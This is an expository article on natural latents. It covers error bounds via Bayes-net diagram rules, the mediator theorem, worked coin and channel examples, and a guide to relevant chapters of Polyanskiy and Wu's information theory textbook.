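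## Tracking errors through Bayes-net diagrams, 2022 to 2025

Wentworth spent some years proving theorems about shared concepts before he and Lorell arrived at natural latents. Nate Soares reviewed that earlier work in 2023, as did Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner. They found the same gap in the theorems, which described infinite limits and gave no error for a finite system.

### Theorems without error terms

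One of those results, the telephone theorem, is about a long chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before. By the data processing inequality, information about the first variable cannot increase along the chain, so it approaches a limit. By the theorem, the information that remains in the limit is whatever the variables far down the chain pass on unchanged.

Suppose each link of a chain copies a fair bit and flips it with probability 0.001. As the number of links goes to infinity, all information about the original bit is lost, so the theorem has nothing to describe. But after 100 links, the last bit still carries 0.56 bits of information about the original. Chan, Lang and Jenner made the same point with a gear, whose speed matters a few feet away but not in another galaxy. They thought most interesting abstractions were of this kind.

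Soares had pressed Wentworth on a different theorem in 2022 and learned that it required infinitely many variables. He wanted to know what it implied about a concept like "window", but there are only finitely many windows. He also built an example in which the mutual information of the infinite system was not the limit of the mutual informations of its finite approximations, so even a very large finite system might behave differently. He noted that this was the reverse of a common situation in physics, where equations work in finite cases but blow up at infinity. He considered the problem fatal to the theorem as it stood, but thought a repair was plausible.

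Wentworth agreed about the finite case. He said he had left his proofs as sketches because he did not yet know the right way to handle finite approximations, and the work had turned out harder than he expected. By the end of 2023, Wentworth and Lorell had published the first version of natural latents, in which every condition allows for some error. They called approximation a major piece that had been missing.

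### A diagram as a factorization

The method comes from a companion post, *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*. It takes a distribution P as given, whereas people usually draw a Bayes net to define one. A diagram then represents a property that P may or may not have, namely that P equals the product of each variable's distribution given its parents. Only missing arrows constrain P, so fully independent variables satisfy every diagram.

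The error of a diagram is the KL divergence from P to that product. Put the variables in an order in which all arrows point forward. The chain rule for KL divergence, in section 2.5 of Cover and Thomas, then splits the error into one term per variable:

error = Σ I(Xᵢ ; earlier variables | parents of Xᵢ).

Each term is the information that the earlier variables carry about Xᵢ beyond what its parents carry. For the chain A → B → C, the only non-zero term is I(A;C|B). The fork A ← B → C has the same error. For the collider A → B ← C, the error is I(A;C), because C has no parents and A comes before it.

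### The four rules

Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper needs four rules for turning diagrams into other diagrams. One of them, the Frankenstein rule, combines several diagrams into one. Suppose P satisfies two diagrams over the same variables, with errors ε₁ and ε₂, and one ordering of the variables is consistent with both. If we build a new diagram by taking each variable's incoming arrows from either of the two, its error is at most ε₁ + ε₂. This is because the new error has one term per variable, copied from the diagram that supplied that variable's arrows. The terms we left out cannot be negative (section 2.6), so the total is no larger than the sum of the old errors.

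Adding only the terms we used gives a tighter bound. Let three variables be copies of one fair bit, so each shares 1 bit with the other two. The simple rule gives a bound of 3 bits on the error of treating all three as independent. But the first variable has nothing before it, so its term is zero and the tighter bound is 2 bits, which is the exact error.

The shared ordering is necessary. Any two variables satisfy both A → B and B → A, so if we could take A's incoming arrows from the first diagram and B's from the second, we would have no arrows and would wrongly conclude that any two variables are independent.

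Factorization transfer concerns a second distribution. If Q satisfies a diagram exactly and D(P‖Q) ≤ ε, then P satisfies the same diagram to within ε. For the proof, start from the ratio P(xᵢ|earlier)/Q(xᵢ|parents) for each variable, and multiply and divide it by P(xᵢ|parents). Taking logarithms and averaging gives

D(P‖Q) = (P's error on the diagram) + Σ E D(P(xᵢ|parents) ‖ Q(xᵢ|parents)).

The last sum is non-negative, which proves the rule. The proof again uses two textbook facts, the chain rule and non-negativity. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and we model two flips as fair and independent. The divergence is 0.237 bits, so by the rule the flips are independent to within 0.237 bits. In fact they are exactly independent, and the whole divergence comes from modeling the coin as fair.

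The bookkeeping rule applies whenever a single diagram G implies another diagram H, meaning that every distribution that satisfies G exactly also satisfies H exactly. In that case, the error of any distribution P on H is at most its error on G. To prove this, let Q be the product of P's conditional distributions that G specifies, so that D(P‖Q) is P's error on G. Q satisfies G, so it also satisfies H, and factorization transfer from Q to P gives the bound.

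The original post had a list of separate bookkeeping rules, one of which was wrong. That rule allowed reversing arrows inside any group of variables that are all connected to each other. Applying it to B and C in A → B → C gives A → B ← C. If all three variables are copies of a fair bit, the first diagram has no error, but the second has an error of 1 bit. A reader helped find the mistake, and in October 2024 the single rule above replaced the list.

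The dangly bit lemma applies when one variable is nearly a function of another. The diagram Y ← X → Y, which contains two copies of Y, has error H(Y|X). Suppose a diagram over X and other variables Z has error ε. If we add Y as a child of X, the error becomes ε + I(Y;Z|X) by the chain rule. Since I(Y;Z|X) is at most H(Y|X), the new error is at most ε + H(Y|X).

One commenter had tried to prove an early natural-latent theorem from the graphoid axioms, the standard rules for manipulating statements of independence. The attempt took two or three days and gave weaker error bounds. The diagram rules are quicker, and they are safe to use with errors because each follows from the chain rule and non-negativity. For the same reason, they can't reproduce the intersection rule, which fails under small errors.

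### What to read about graphs

The bookkeeping rule requires the reader to know which exact independences follow from a diagram. This is the one thing that Cover and Thomas don't teach. The test is d-separation. A set of variables C blocks a path in either of two cases:

- the path passes through a member of C as a chain (→ c →) or a fork (← c →);
- the path contains a collider (→ v ←) where neither v nor anything downstream of v is in C.

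If C blocks every path between A and B, then A and B are independent given C in every distribution that satisfies the diagram. You can check that diagram G implies diagram H by testing each of the independences that define H, one per variable, for d-separation in G.

Wentworth and Lorell cite Judea Pearl's *Causality* (second edition, 2009) for their notation. Section 1.2 and the end of section 1.1, which covers the graphoid axioms, are enough. The rest of the book is about interventions, which these proofs don't use. Arrows in the proofs need not point from cause to effect, and you can reverse a chain if that helps. Daphne Koller and Nir Friedman's *Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2009) is slower and has more examples. Section 3.3 covers d-separation and explains when two diagrams are equivalent. Section 8.5, on projections, is the textbook setting for factorization transfer.

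The bookkeeping rule also gives a short proof of Kenig's result that any independence implied by a Bayes net has an error no larger than the net's. The proof uses a diagram with C first, arrows from C to A and to B, and arrows from all earlier variables into each remaining one. The diagram's only error is I(A;B|C). Database researchers were proving some of the same bounds at about the same time, though Wentworth said he had never seen anyone else do quite this kind of algebra.

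### The mediator theorem

Let M be a mediator between X1 and X2, and let R be a redundant latent. The theorem is that H(R|M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red. With the rules in hand, the diagram proof is short:

1. The diagram X1 ← M → X2 has error ε_med.
2. Hang one copy of R on X1 and another on X2. By the dangly bit lemma, the diagram R ← X1 ← M → X2 → R has an error of at most ε_med + H(R|X1) + H(R|X2).
3. M blocks the only path between the two copies of R. By bookkeeping, R ← M → R has an error no larger than this, and that error is H(R|M).

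The algebraic proof given earlier, from chapter 2 of Cover and Thomas, reaches the same bound. Diagrams make a proof easier to find, but it is easier to see where a bound is loose in the algebra. The factor of 2 is not loose in general. For example, let M be a constant, let X1 and X2 be independent bits that are each rarely 1, and let R be the pair. The mediation error is zero, each bit leaves the other's entropy unexplained, and H(R|M) equals the sum of those two entropies.

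The 2023 version of the theorem assumed only stochastic redundancy, and it also required M and R to be independent given the observables. Suppose X1 is a fair bit, X2 is a constant, M is an unrelated coin flip, and R records whether M and X1 differ. M mediates exactly, and the stochastic redundancy errors are also zero because R is independent of the observables. But given M, R determines X1, so M does not account for what R reveals about the observables. Deterministic redundancy rules this case out because knowing X1 still leaves one bit of uncertainty about R.

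About a year before the 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell wrote one centered on the stochastic conditions. They came to consider it mediocre because its guarantees were less satisfying and every result had a confusing caveat.

### A thousand coin flips and their median

In the coin example from the 2025 paper, Carol flips a coin in two batches of 1,000, and R is the median of the first batch. The only error is the uncertainty that remains about R after seeing the second batch.

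With a uniform prior on the bias, the number of heads in the second batch is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000. Each number implies a distribution for the heads in the first batch, and so a probability that heads wins. The error is the entropy of that probability, averaged over the 1,001 cases. Wentworth and Lorell's script calculates the 0.058 bits quoted earlier this way, counting a tie at 500 as heads. As a rough check, they note that the median is in doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 6%, and that the uncertainty in that region is about 1 bit.

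Someone who knows the bias has about 0.041 bits of uncertainty about the median, by a normal approximation. The theorem's bound of 0.12 bits is nearly three times this value, and the tighter bound of 0.058 bits is about 40% above it.

By the same approximation, the redundancy error is about 1.84/√n bits, where n is the batch size, so four times as many flips halve it. The half-bit error for the bias itself, calculated earlier, does not shrink in this way. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, a post from July 2026, reports the same figure for long runs of a biased die.

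We can't safely replace the unknown bias with something we can compute, such as the total number of heads in both batches. Wentworth and Lorell warn against the equivalent replacement for a die. Anyone who knows the total and has seen one batch can subtract to get the number of heads in the other. For Carol's coin, that gives a mediation error of about 5.1 bits and redundancy errors of about 6.1 bits each, even though the total is an excellent estimate of the bias. These errors come from the low-order digits of the total. Wentworth and Lorell say that the subtlest mistakes with natural latents tend to come from forgetting that the small uncertainty about the latent, here the bias, matters.

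### Why two blocks are better than many observables

Carol could also treat each of her 2,000 flips as an observable. A single flip says little about the median, so the redundancy condition has to be weaker: all the flips except any one should nearly determine R. If mediation is exact and the observables together determine R, the chain rule gives

H(R|M) ≤ Σ H(R | all observables except Xᵢ).

The bound has one term for every observable. Removing one flip from the first batch leaves the median uncertain only if the other 999 flips contain exactly 499 heads. This has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and leaves about 1 bit of uncertainty, so the term for each flip in the first batch is about 0.001 bits. Flips in the second batch contribute nothing. The 1,000 terms from the first batch add up to about 1 bit, which is the median's entire entropy, so the bound is worthless.

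With two blocks, the bound has only two redundancy terms, 0 and 0.058 bits. The larger term is nearly 60 times the error for a single flip, but the total is still 17 times smaller.

Grouping requires more of the latent, because each block alone must determine it. That is reasonable for the bias of a coin or the temperature of a gas, where half the data determines the latent nearly as well as all of it. A latent that can be determined only from nearly all the data would fail the two-block condition, and the weaker bound might be the only one available.

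### Tiny mixtures

All these results assume that the two agents make exactly the same predictions about the observables. In June 2024, Wentworth showed in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* that agents with nearly the same predictions can have very different natural latents.

X1 is the random million-bit input to a communication channel and X2 is the million-bit output. If the channel works, the output is a copy of the input. If it is broken, the output is random and independent of the input. Alice assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ (about one in 10¹⁵) to the channel being broken, and Bob assigns the same probability to it working.

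Alice expects the output to match the input, and she gives each matching pair a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bob gives each matching pair about 2⁻⁵⁰ times that probability, since two independent strings of this length essentially never match. The log ratio is 50 bits, and Alice is nearly certain to see a matching pair, so D(Alice‖Bob) is about 50 bits. Bob expects a mismatch, and Alice gives each mismatched pair 2⁻⁵⁰ times his probability, so D(Bob‖Alice) is also about 50 bits.

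Alice can use a copy of X1 as her latent. It mediates exactly, and X2 determines it unless the channel is broken, so her redundancy error is about 2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000, or 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits. Bob can use a constant. His only error is the mutual information between X1 and X2, which he puts at about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits. Both latents are very nearly natural, even though Bob's contains none of the million bits about the observables that Alice's contains.

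The table shows each latent's largest error, in bits, under each agent's predictions. The last row is for a third latent, which equals X1 if the input and output match and "no match" otherwise.

| Latent | Alice's predictions | Bob's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of X1 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 1,000,000 |
| Constant | about 1,000,000 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| X1 if they match, else "no match" | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

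This example rules out any bound proportional to the divergence. With a channel of N bits and a doubt of 2⁻ᵏ, the divergence is about k bits, the errors are about N/2ᵏ bits, and the latents differ by N bits. If k is 50 and N is 2⁴⁰, the divergence is about 50 bits and the errors are about 0.001 bits, but the latents differ by about a trillion bits.

The 50-bit divergence between Alice's and Bob's predictions is small compared with the million bits it takes to describe an input, but large by most other standards. The total variation between their predictions is almost 1, so a single observation of the channel would almost certainly show which of them was right. The construction can't bring them much closer, because keeping the errors below ε requires a divergence of at least about log₂(N/ε), which is 30 bits for a million-bit channel and an ε of 0.001. It therefore doesn't tell us what happens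 when two agents differ by a fraction of a bit.

Wentworth considers other measures of closeness, but he is reluctant to give up KL divergence because he hopes to connect the theory to thermodynamics. One reader doubted anything needed fixing, since a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can rightly change how neuroscientists divide up the brain, even though it contains very few bits compared with a brain. Another reader thought a realistic agent with two incompatible hypotheses would keep a separate set of concepts for each and try to find out which applied.

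The last row of the table does roughly that, and it is a better latent than either of the others for both agents. Alice and Bob disagree about how often it will take the value "no match", but agree on what each value implies about the input and output. The counterexample therefore shows that some natural latents don't carry over between such agents, though the agents may still have a natural latent in common. Wentworth's post makes a similar point with a latent built by resampling, and an addendum from July 2024 bounds the mismatch between two agents' versions of it by the number of observables times the divergence.

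A follow-up from August 2024, *A Robust Natural Latent Over a Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, turns this into a requirement. If a latent over a mixture of distributions stays approximately natural when the mixture weights change, it is approximately natural for each distribution in the mixture. The latent in the last row meets the requirement to within 1 bit, whatever the probability that the channel is broken, while the copy and the constant each miss it by up to a million bits.

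The 2025 paper still assumes exact agreement about the observables. Near-mixtures like this one also cause difficulty when there is only one distribution. According to *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, the remaining hard cases for turning stochastic latents into deterministic ones are near-mixtures, which methods based on Gaussian variables cannot handle.

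## Polyanskiy and Wu's textbook of 2025 and the chapters that apply

The diagram rules work because KL divergence has a chain rule and is never negative. But KL divergence can be infinite for two distributions that hardly differ. Suppose P gives two outcomes probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, and Q gives them 1 and 0. Ten draws would usually not reveal which distribution they came from, yet D(P‖Q) is infinite. A reader who needs a divergence that stays finite can find one in *Information Theory: From Coding to Learning*.

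### The book and its free draft

Polyanskiy and Wu's textbook appeared in print in February 2025, with 748 pages and more than 210 exercises. The free draft from November 2023 has the same 33 chapters. Section and exercise numbers below come from the draft and may differ in print.

Polyanskiy and Wu wrote the book for a first course taken by graduate students and final-year undergraduates, or for a second course on selected topics. They expect Cover and Thomas's book to stay relevant, but point out that it deals almost entirely with long sequences, Shannon's measures and finite alphabets. They treat information more broadly, as the difference between two beliefs about a system, with KL divergence as one of several ways to measure it.

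A reader needs a solid course in probability. Many proofs also use measure theory, but the textbook's plan for an introductory class leaves it out and covers only discrete variables.

### One family of divergences

Chapter 7 is the main reason to open the book. Let f be a convex function on the positive numbers with f(1) = 0. The f-divergence of P from Q is

D_f(P‖Q) = Σ Q(x) f(P(x)/Q(x)).

If Q(x) is zero and P(x) is not, the term for x is P(x)·f′(∞), where f′(∞) is the limit of f(t)/t as t grows. Such an outcome can therefore make the divergence infinite only if f′(∞) is infinite. The table uses natural logarithms.

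| Divergence | f(t) | f′(∞) | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | t ln t | ∞ | ∞ |
| Total variation (TV) | \|t − 1\|/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Squared Hellinger (H²) | (1 − √t)² | 1 | 2 |
| Chi-squared (χ²) | (t − 1)² | ∞ | ∞ |
| Jensen-Shannon (JS) | ½[t ln(2t/(t+1)) + ln(2/(t+1))] | ½ ln 2 | ln 2 |

H² is Σ(√P(x) − √Q(x))² and χ² is Σ(P(x) − Q(x))²/Q(x). The Jensen-Shannon divergence here is the average of two KL divergences, from P and from Q to their midpoint. The draft uses the sum, so its values are twice as large, and the inequalities below are adjusted for this.

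For P = (0.99, 0.01) and Q = (1, 0), the midpoint M is (0.995, 0.005). D(P‖M) = 0.99 ln(0.99/0.995) + 0.01 ln 2, which is about 0.0019 nats, and D(Q‖M) = ln(1/0.995), which is about 0.0050 nats. Their average is about 0.0035 nats. The next table compares this pair with another that has the same total variation.

| | P = (0.99, 0.01), Q = (1, 0) | P = (0.51, 0.49), Q = (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.01 | 0.01 |
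| D(P‖Q) | ∞ | 0.0002 |
| D(Q‖P) | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| χ²(P‖Q) | ∞ | 0.0004 |
| H² | 0.0100 | 0.0001 |
| JS | 0.0035 | 0.00005 |

### Data processing for every f

Every f-divergence obeys the data processing inequality. Pass X through a Markov kernel K(y|x), once with X drawn from P and once with X drawn from Q. The joint probabilities are P(x)K(y|x) and Q(x)K(y|x), and K cancels from their ratio. The ratio of the output probabilities is therefore an average of the input ratios:

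P(y)/Q(y) = Σ Q(x|y) · P(x)/Q(x), summed over x.

By Jensen's inequality, f of this average is at most the average of f. Multiplying by Q(y) and summing over y gives

D_f(P_Y‖Q_Y) ≤ Σ Q(x,y) f(P(x)/Q(x)) = D_f(P_X‖Q_X).

The argument needs a small addition if P gives positive probability to values of x that have zero probability under Q. These values add to P(y), but the slope of f never exceeds f′(∞), so the f′(∞) terms on the right are at least as large as the resulting increase on the left.

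### Pinsker's inequality

Pinsker's inequality, used earlier to turn a redundancy error into a simulation error, is D(P‖Q) ≥ 2·TV² in nats. To prove it, let E be the event on which P and Q differ most, with probabilities p and q, so that TV = p − q. Recording only whether E happened is a form of processing, so D(P‖Q) is at least the divergence between two coins with biases p and q. That divergence is

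∫ (p − t)/(t(1 − t)) dt ≥ 4 ∫ (p − t) dt = 2(p − q)²,

with both integrals running from q to p. The inequality holds because t(1 − t) is never more than 1/4.

No constant larger than 2 would work. The nearly fair coin in the table has a divergence of 0.0002, which is almost exactly 2 × 0.01². For large divergences, though, Pinsker's inequality is weak. Section 7.5 has a better one,

D ≥ ln((1 + TV)/(1 − TV)) − 2TV/(1 + TV).

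At D = 2 nats it limits total variation to about 0.90, slightly better than the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality.

Total variation gives no upper bound on D in general, but if every outcome has probability at least q_min under Q, then D ≤ ln(1 + 2TV²/q_min). If Q is uniform over million-pixel black-and-white images, q_min is 2^(−1,000,000), and a total variation of 0.001 gives a useless bound of almost a million bits.

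### How to find the best comparison

Pinsker's inequality took a special argument, but the joint range method, due to Peter Harremoës and Igor Vajda, finds the best possible inequality between any two f-divergences. The joint range is the set of points obtained by plotting one divergence against the other for every pair of distributions, and its boundary gives the best inequality.

Although P and Q can have any number of outcomes, by Harremoës and Vajda's theorem it is enough to plot the points for pairs of biased coins and then take the convex hull, which means filling in all the straight lines between points. Four outcomes are enough to reach every point of the joint range.

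The hull appears because we can toss a coin to choose between two pairs of distributions and include the result in the observation. Each f-divergence of the combined pair is then the average of its values for the two original pairs. The harder part of the proof is the converse, which breaks any pair on finitely many outcomes into a mixture of pairs that each use at most two outcomes.

Checking coins alone is not enough to bound squared Hellinger distance (H²) in terms of total variation (TV). Two coins with a TV of 0.1 have an H² of at most 0.103, but P = (0.9, 0.1, 0) and Q = (0.9, 0, 0.1) have the same TV and an H² of 0.2. A bound derived only from coins would therefore be wrong. The convex hull gives the correct bound, H² ≤ 2TV.

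These are the comparisons most likely to be useful, in nats, with h(p) the entropy of a coin of bias p:

| Divergences | Inequality |
|---|---|
| KL and TV | KL ≥ 2TV² |
| KL and H² | KL ≥ 2 ln(2/(2 − H²)) ≥ H² |
| KL and χ² | KL ≤ ln(1 + χ²) ≤ χ² |
| TV and χ² | TV ≤ ½√χ² |
| TV and H² | H²/2 ≤ TV ≤ H√(1 − H²/4) |
| JS and TV | ln 2 − h((1 − TV)/2) ≤ JS ≤ TV ln 2 |
| JS and H² | H²/4 ≤ JS ≤ H² ln 2 |

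None of them depends on the number of outcomes. The last row is especially convenient because we can use it to replace JS with H², or H² with JS, and lose only a constant factor, without introducing a square root.

The row comparing JS with TV also follows from two inequalities on the probability of guessing wrong. If a fair coin decides whether X is drawn from P or Q, the mutual information between the coin and X is JS, and the best guess of the coin from X is wrong with probability (1 − TV)/2. Fano's inequality then gives the lower bound on JS. The upper bound follows from the Hellman-Raviv bound, by which the best guess is wrong with probability at most half the conditional entropy of the coin given X, in bits.

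Polyanskiy and Wu compare JS and H² through the Le Cam divergence, ½Σ(P(x) − Q(x))²/(P(x) + Q(x)). They call its square root the Le Cam distance, which is different from the distance between experiments built from deficiencies. The function f that the draft prints for this divergence gives half the value of this formula, so the formula is safer to use.

### The cost of leaving KL

The other four divergences lack KL's chain rule, so redefining every natural-latent error with one of them would break most of the proofs. It can also hide an error. If we measure the dependence between two variables by the total variation between their joint distribution and the product of their marginals, one reading of Bob's hidden bit has a dependence of 0.447 on the bit, and so do both readings together. The second reading never improves Bob's best guess, because when the two readings disagree, the bit is equally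 likely to be 0 or 1. But the second reading adds 0.171 bits of information about the hidden bit, which is the stochastic redundancy error.

Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger have a partial substitute. Their square roots, √JS and H, are metrics and obey the triangle inequality. Let P and Q be joint distributions of X and Y, and let R combine P's distribution of X with Q's rule for Y given X. Then

√JS(P,R) ≤ √JS(P,Q) + √JS(Q,R).

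Q and R share a rule for Y, so JS(Q,R) equals the JS divergence between their distributions of X, which is at most JS(P,Q) by data processing. Hence JS(P,R) ≤ 4·JS(P,Q). The left side is the average divergence between the two rules for Y, with X drawn from P. The chain rule gives the same bound for KL with a constant of 1, so using JS, which is always finite, makes the constant four times larger. A 2025 proof about natural latents relied on the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

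### When a divergence behaves like chi-squared

In the table of two pairs, total variation is the same but JS differs by a factor of about 70. Section 7.10 explains the gap. Mix a small amount λ of P into Q to get R = (1 − λ)Q + λP. Theorem 7.20 has three assumptions:

- f has a continuous second derivative on the positive numbers;
- f″(t) stays bounded as t goes to infinity;
- χ²(P‖Q) is finite.

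Then, as λ goes to zero,

D_f(R‖Q)/λ² → ½ f″(1) χ²(P‖Q).

If χ²(P‖Q) is infinite and f″(1) is positive, the ratio on the left goes to infinity instead. Since f″(1) is 1 for KL, 1/2 for H² and 1/4 for JS, these divergences are about χ²/2, χ²/4 and χ²/8 close to Q. The nearly fair coin has a χ² of 0.0004, and its column in the table matches χ²/2, χ²/4 and χ²/8. Total variation is excluded because its f has a corner at t = 1.

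The pair with Q = (1, 0) violates the assumption about χ², but Theorem 7.19 covers it. If D_f(P‖Q) is finite and f is differentiable at 1, then D_f(R‖Q)/λ, where R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, tends as λ → 0 to f′(∞) times the probability under P of outcomes that have probability zero under Q. When this probability is positive, JS shrinks in proportion to λ instead of λ². Mixing 1% of (0, 1) into (1, 0) should therefore give a JS of about 0.01 × ½ ln 2, or 0.0035.

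Theorem 7.20 is a limit for one fixed P and one fixed Q, with no bound on how small λ must be, so it does not by itself justify using the χ² approximation inside an error bound. Suppose an outcome has probability one in a million under Q and we raise that probability by 0.01. The χ² of the change is about 100, so the approximation gives a JS of 12.5 nats, although JS can never exceed 0.69. The true value is about 0.0035. Natural latents often involve rare combinations like this one, so a proof that uses the approximation has to control them separately.

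### What chapters 2 to 4 add to Cover and Thomas

Section 2.4 has the general definition of a Markov kernel. Section 2.5 uses kernels to state the data processing inequality for KL together with its equality case. Expanding the joint divergence in both orders gives the exact loss:

D(P_X‖Q_X) − D(P_Y‖Q_Y) = average of D(P(x|y)‖Q(x|y)) over y drawn from P.

A proof that keeps the right-hand side, instead of only noting that it is nonnegative, has one more term to use. Section 2.5 also shows that the divergence from any joint distribution P to a product of Qs equals the divergence from P to the product of its own marginals plus the sum of the divergences from each marginal of P to the corresponding Q. This is the factorization transfer rule for a diagram with no arrows.

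Section 3.4 covers conditional independence and states d-separation in one paragraph. Polyanskiy and Wu recommend mastering the test even though they rarely use it in the book. Section 3.5 defines sufficiency by simulation and without a prior, which makes it a good step from Cover and Thomas to Le Cam. It treats only the exact case, so approximate sufficiency requires other books.

Section 3.6 proves Fano's inequality by data processing, comparing the true distribution with one in which the guess is useless. The same method gives a version that doesn't mention the number of outcomes. If the most likely value of Λ has probability p_max, and a guess from X1 is wrong with probability Pe, then

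I(Λ;X1) ≥ (1 − Pe) log(1/p_max) − h(Pe).

If no value of Λ has a probability above 1/1024 and the guess is wrong 1% of the time, X1 carries at least 9.8 bits about Λ. This is true even if Λ has infinitely many values.

Section 4.5 is about continuity. On a finite alphabet, entropy is continuous, and D(P‖Q) is continuous in P if Q is positive everywhere. But D is never continuous in P and Q together. For example, two coins with chances of heads 1/n and 2⁻ⁿ both approach a coin that never lands heads as n grows, but the divergence of the first from the second approaches one bit rather than zero. On infinite alphabets, the only general guarantee is that the divergence between the limits is no larger than the limit inferior of the divergences.

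When the observables have a fixed, finite number of values, all the errors are continuous. An exact stochastic natural latent guarantees an exact deterministic one, so by continuity, small stochastic errors guarantee small deterministic errors. But this argument doesn't show how quickly the deterministic errors shrink as the stochastic errors do, and its bound could get worse without limit as the number of values grows. The hard problem is to find a single explicit rate that holds for any number of values.

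### Strong data processing

For many channels, noise must destroy at least a fixed fraction of the information that passes through. If U → X → Y is a Markov chain, the strong data processing inequality is

I(U;Y) ≤ η · I(U;X),

where η depends only on the channel from X to Y. For a bit flipped with probability δ, η is (1 − 2δ)². At δ = 0.1 this is 0.64, so at least 36% of any information about U is lost, whatever U is.

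The factors multiply along a chain, which gives the telephone theorem one of the finite error terms its reviewers asked for. In the earlier example, with a flip probability of 0.001 per link, η is 0.998², or about 0.996. At most 0.67 bits can remain after 100 links (the true value is 0.56), and at most 0.018 bits after 1,000.

The inequality also applies to mediation. If X2 is a bit and we flip it with probability 0.1, independently of everything else, the mediation error of any latent falls to at most 0.64 of its previous value. The redundancy errors may grow, because the new X2 carries less information about the latent.

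The factor η must be valid for every distribution of X. Section 33.4 defines versions for one fixed distribution, which can be smaller and are closer to the setting of natural latents. For two jointly Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the fixed-distribution factor is ρ².

### Three ways to rank channels

Section 33.7 defines three orders on channels with the same input X. Let Y and Z be the outputs of two such channels.

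- Y's channel is a degradation of Z's if a kernel can simulate Y from Z.
- Z's channel is less noisy if I(U;Z) ≥ I(U;Y) for every variable U that affects the outputs only through X.
- Z's channel is more capable if I(X;Z) ≥ I(X;Y) for every distribution of X.

Each condition implies the ones below it. The noisy and patchy sensors from the discussion of Blackwell's theorem show how much the conditions differ. For each condition, the table shows how often the patchy sensor can be blank and still beat the noisy one, which is wrong 10% of the time.

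| Order | Most blanks allowed |
|---|---|
| The patchy sensor can simulate the noisy one | 20% |
| The patchy sensor is less noisy | 36% |
| The patchy sensor is more capable | 46.9% |

The 36% comes directly from strong data processing. A sensor that is blank a fraction τ of the time is less noisy than a channel exactly when the channel has η ≤ 1 − τ. Here η is 0.64, so τ can be at most 0.36. The 46.9% is h(0.1) in bits and follows from an inequality in exercise I.64.

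The earlier patchy sensor was blank 30% of the time, so it gives at least as much information as the noisy sensor about anything upstream, even though it cannot simulate the noisy sensor. This "less noisy" order may be enough for a theorem about mutual information, but a guarantee for every decision requires simulation.

### What to read first and what to leave

| Draft sections | Use |
|---|---|
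| 2.4–2.5 | Kernels, chain rule, exact loss in data processing |
| 3.4–3.6 | Conditional independence, sufficiency, Fano |
| 4.5 | Continuity and its failures |
| 7.1–7.6 | f-divergences and their comparisons |
| 7.8, 7.10 | Dependence measured by other divergences; local behavior |
| 33.2, 33.7 | Strong data processing, channel orders |

Chapters 5, 6, 8 and 9 can wait, and so can Parts II to V, on compression, hypothesis testing, channel coding and rate distortion, apart from section 25.3 on Wyner's common information. Sections 7.11 to 7.14 cover Fisher information, Rényi divergences, formulas for divergences as maxima, and technical proofs. Most of Part VI concerns estimation from samples. Polyanskiy and Wu mark difficult sections with asterisks, and a first-time reader can skip nearly all of them.

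A reader who works only with finite alphabets can avoid measure theory by translating the notation. The Radon-Nikodym derivative dP/dQ is the ratio P(x)/Q(x), P ≪ Q means that P(x) is zero wherever Q(x) is, and an integral is a sum. Working with finite alphabets is less restrictive than it looks because, by Theorem 7.6, any f-divergence is the supremum of the values obtained by grouping the outcomes into finitely many cells.

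Continuous latents also require sigma-algebras, Radon-Nikodym derivatives, the dominated convergence theorem, and conditional distributions on standard Borel spaces, which include all the usual spaces. Example 2.5 shows that on a badly chosen space, Y can be equal to X and independent of X at the same time. The 2016 lecture notes by Polyanskiy and Wu have a section called "How to avoid measurability problems?"

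### Three exercises

The solutions manual is for instructors, but the draft has hints for many exercises, and these three are manageable without a manual.

Exercise I.20 is to bound the difference between the entropies of two distributions P and Q in terms of their total variation distance (TV). The proof draws X from P and Y from Q jointly so that they differ with probability equal to the TV, then applies Fano's inequality. The bound contains the logarithm of the number of outcomes, and working through the proof shows where it enters. The draft's hint refers to part (a) of Theorem 7.7, but the relevant formula is in part (b).

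Exercise I.29 is to prove the intersection rule when every value of C is possible with every value of B. A harder part is to find all the counterexamples with binary variables when some combinations are impossible. A good next step is to allow small errors in the assumptions. Kenig's example shows that no constant multiple of those errors bounds the error in the conclusion.

Exercise I.43 covers substitutes for the chain rule. The total variation between two joint distributions is at most the sum of the average total variations between their conditional distributions. For Hellinger distance H, the bound is a similar sum of the square roots of the average H² terms. If 100 variables each contribute an average H² of 10⁻⁶, the total H is at most 0.1, and so H² is at most 0.01. Polyanskiy and Wu also cite a deeper theorem that bounds H² by a universal constant times the plain sum, here 0.0001.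 JS and H² are within constant factors of each other, so JS has a bound of the same kind.

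## A failed proof and a change of divergence in 2025

In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with errors not much larger, such as by a factor of 2 or 3. The bound had to go to zero with ε and also hold for large ε, so they ruled out small-ε approximations unless the solver could prove that these extended to every ε.

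In August they published their own proof and closed the bounty. In October Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, who had planned to try for the bounty, showed that one step was false because it relied on a small-ε approximation that doesn't hold in general. Chapter 7 of Polyanskiy and Wu's textbook has nearly everything a reader needs to find the mistake and follow the repair.

### Resampling a latent

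The August proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, has two halves. The first replaces Λ with a latent Λ′ that depends on X2 alone, drawn from P(Λ|x2). Wentworth and Lorell had used this construction, called resampling, in an earlier post, *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*. X1 adds no information about Λ′ once we know X2, so one redundancy error is exactly zero.

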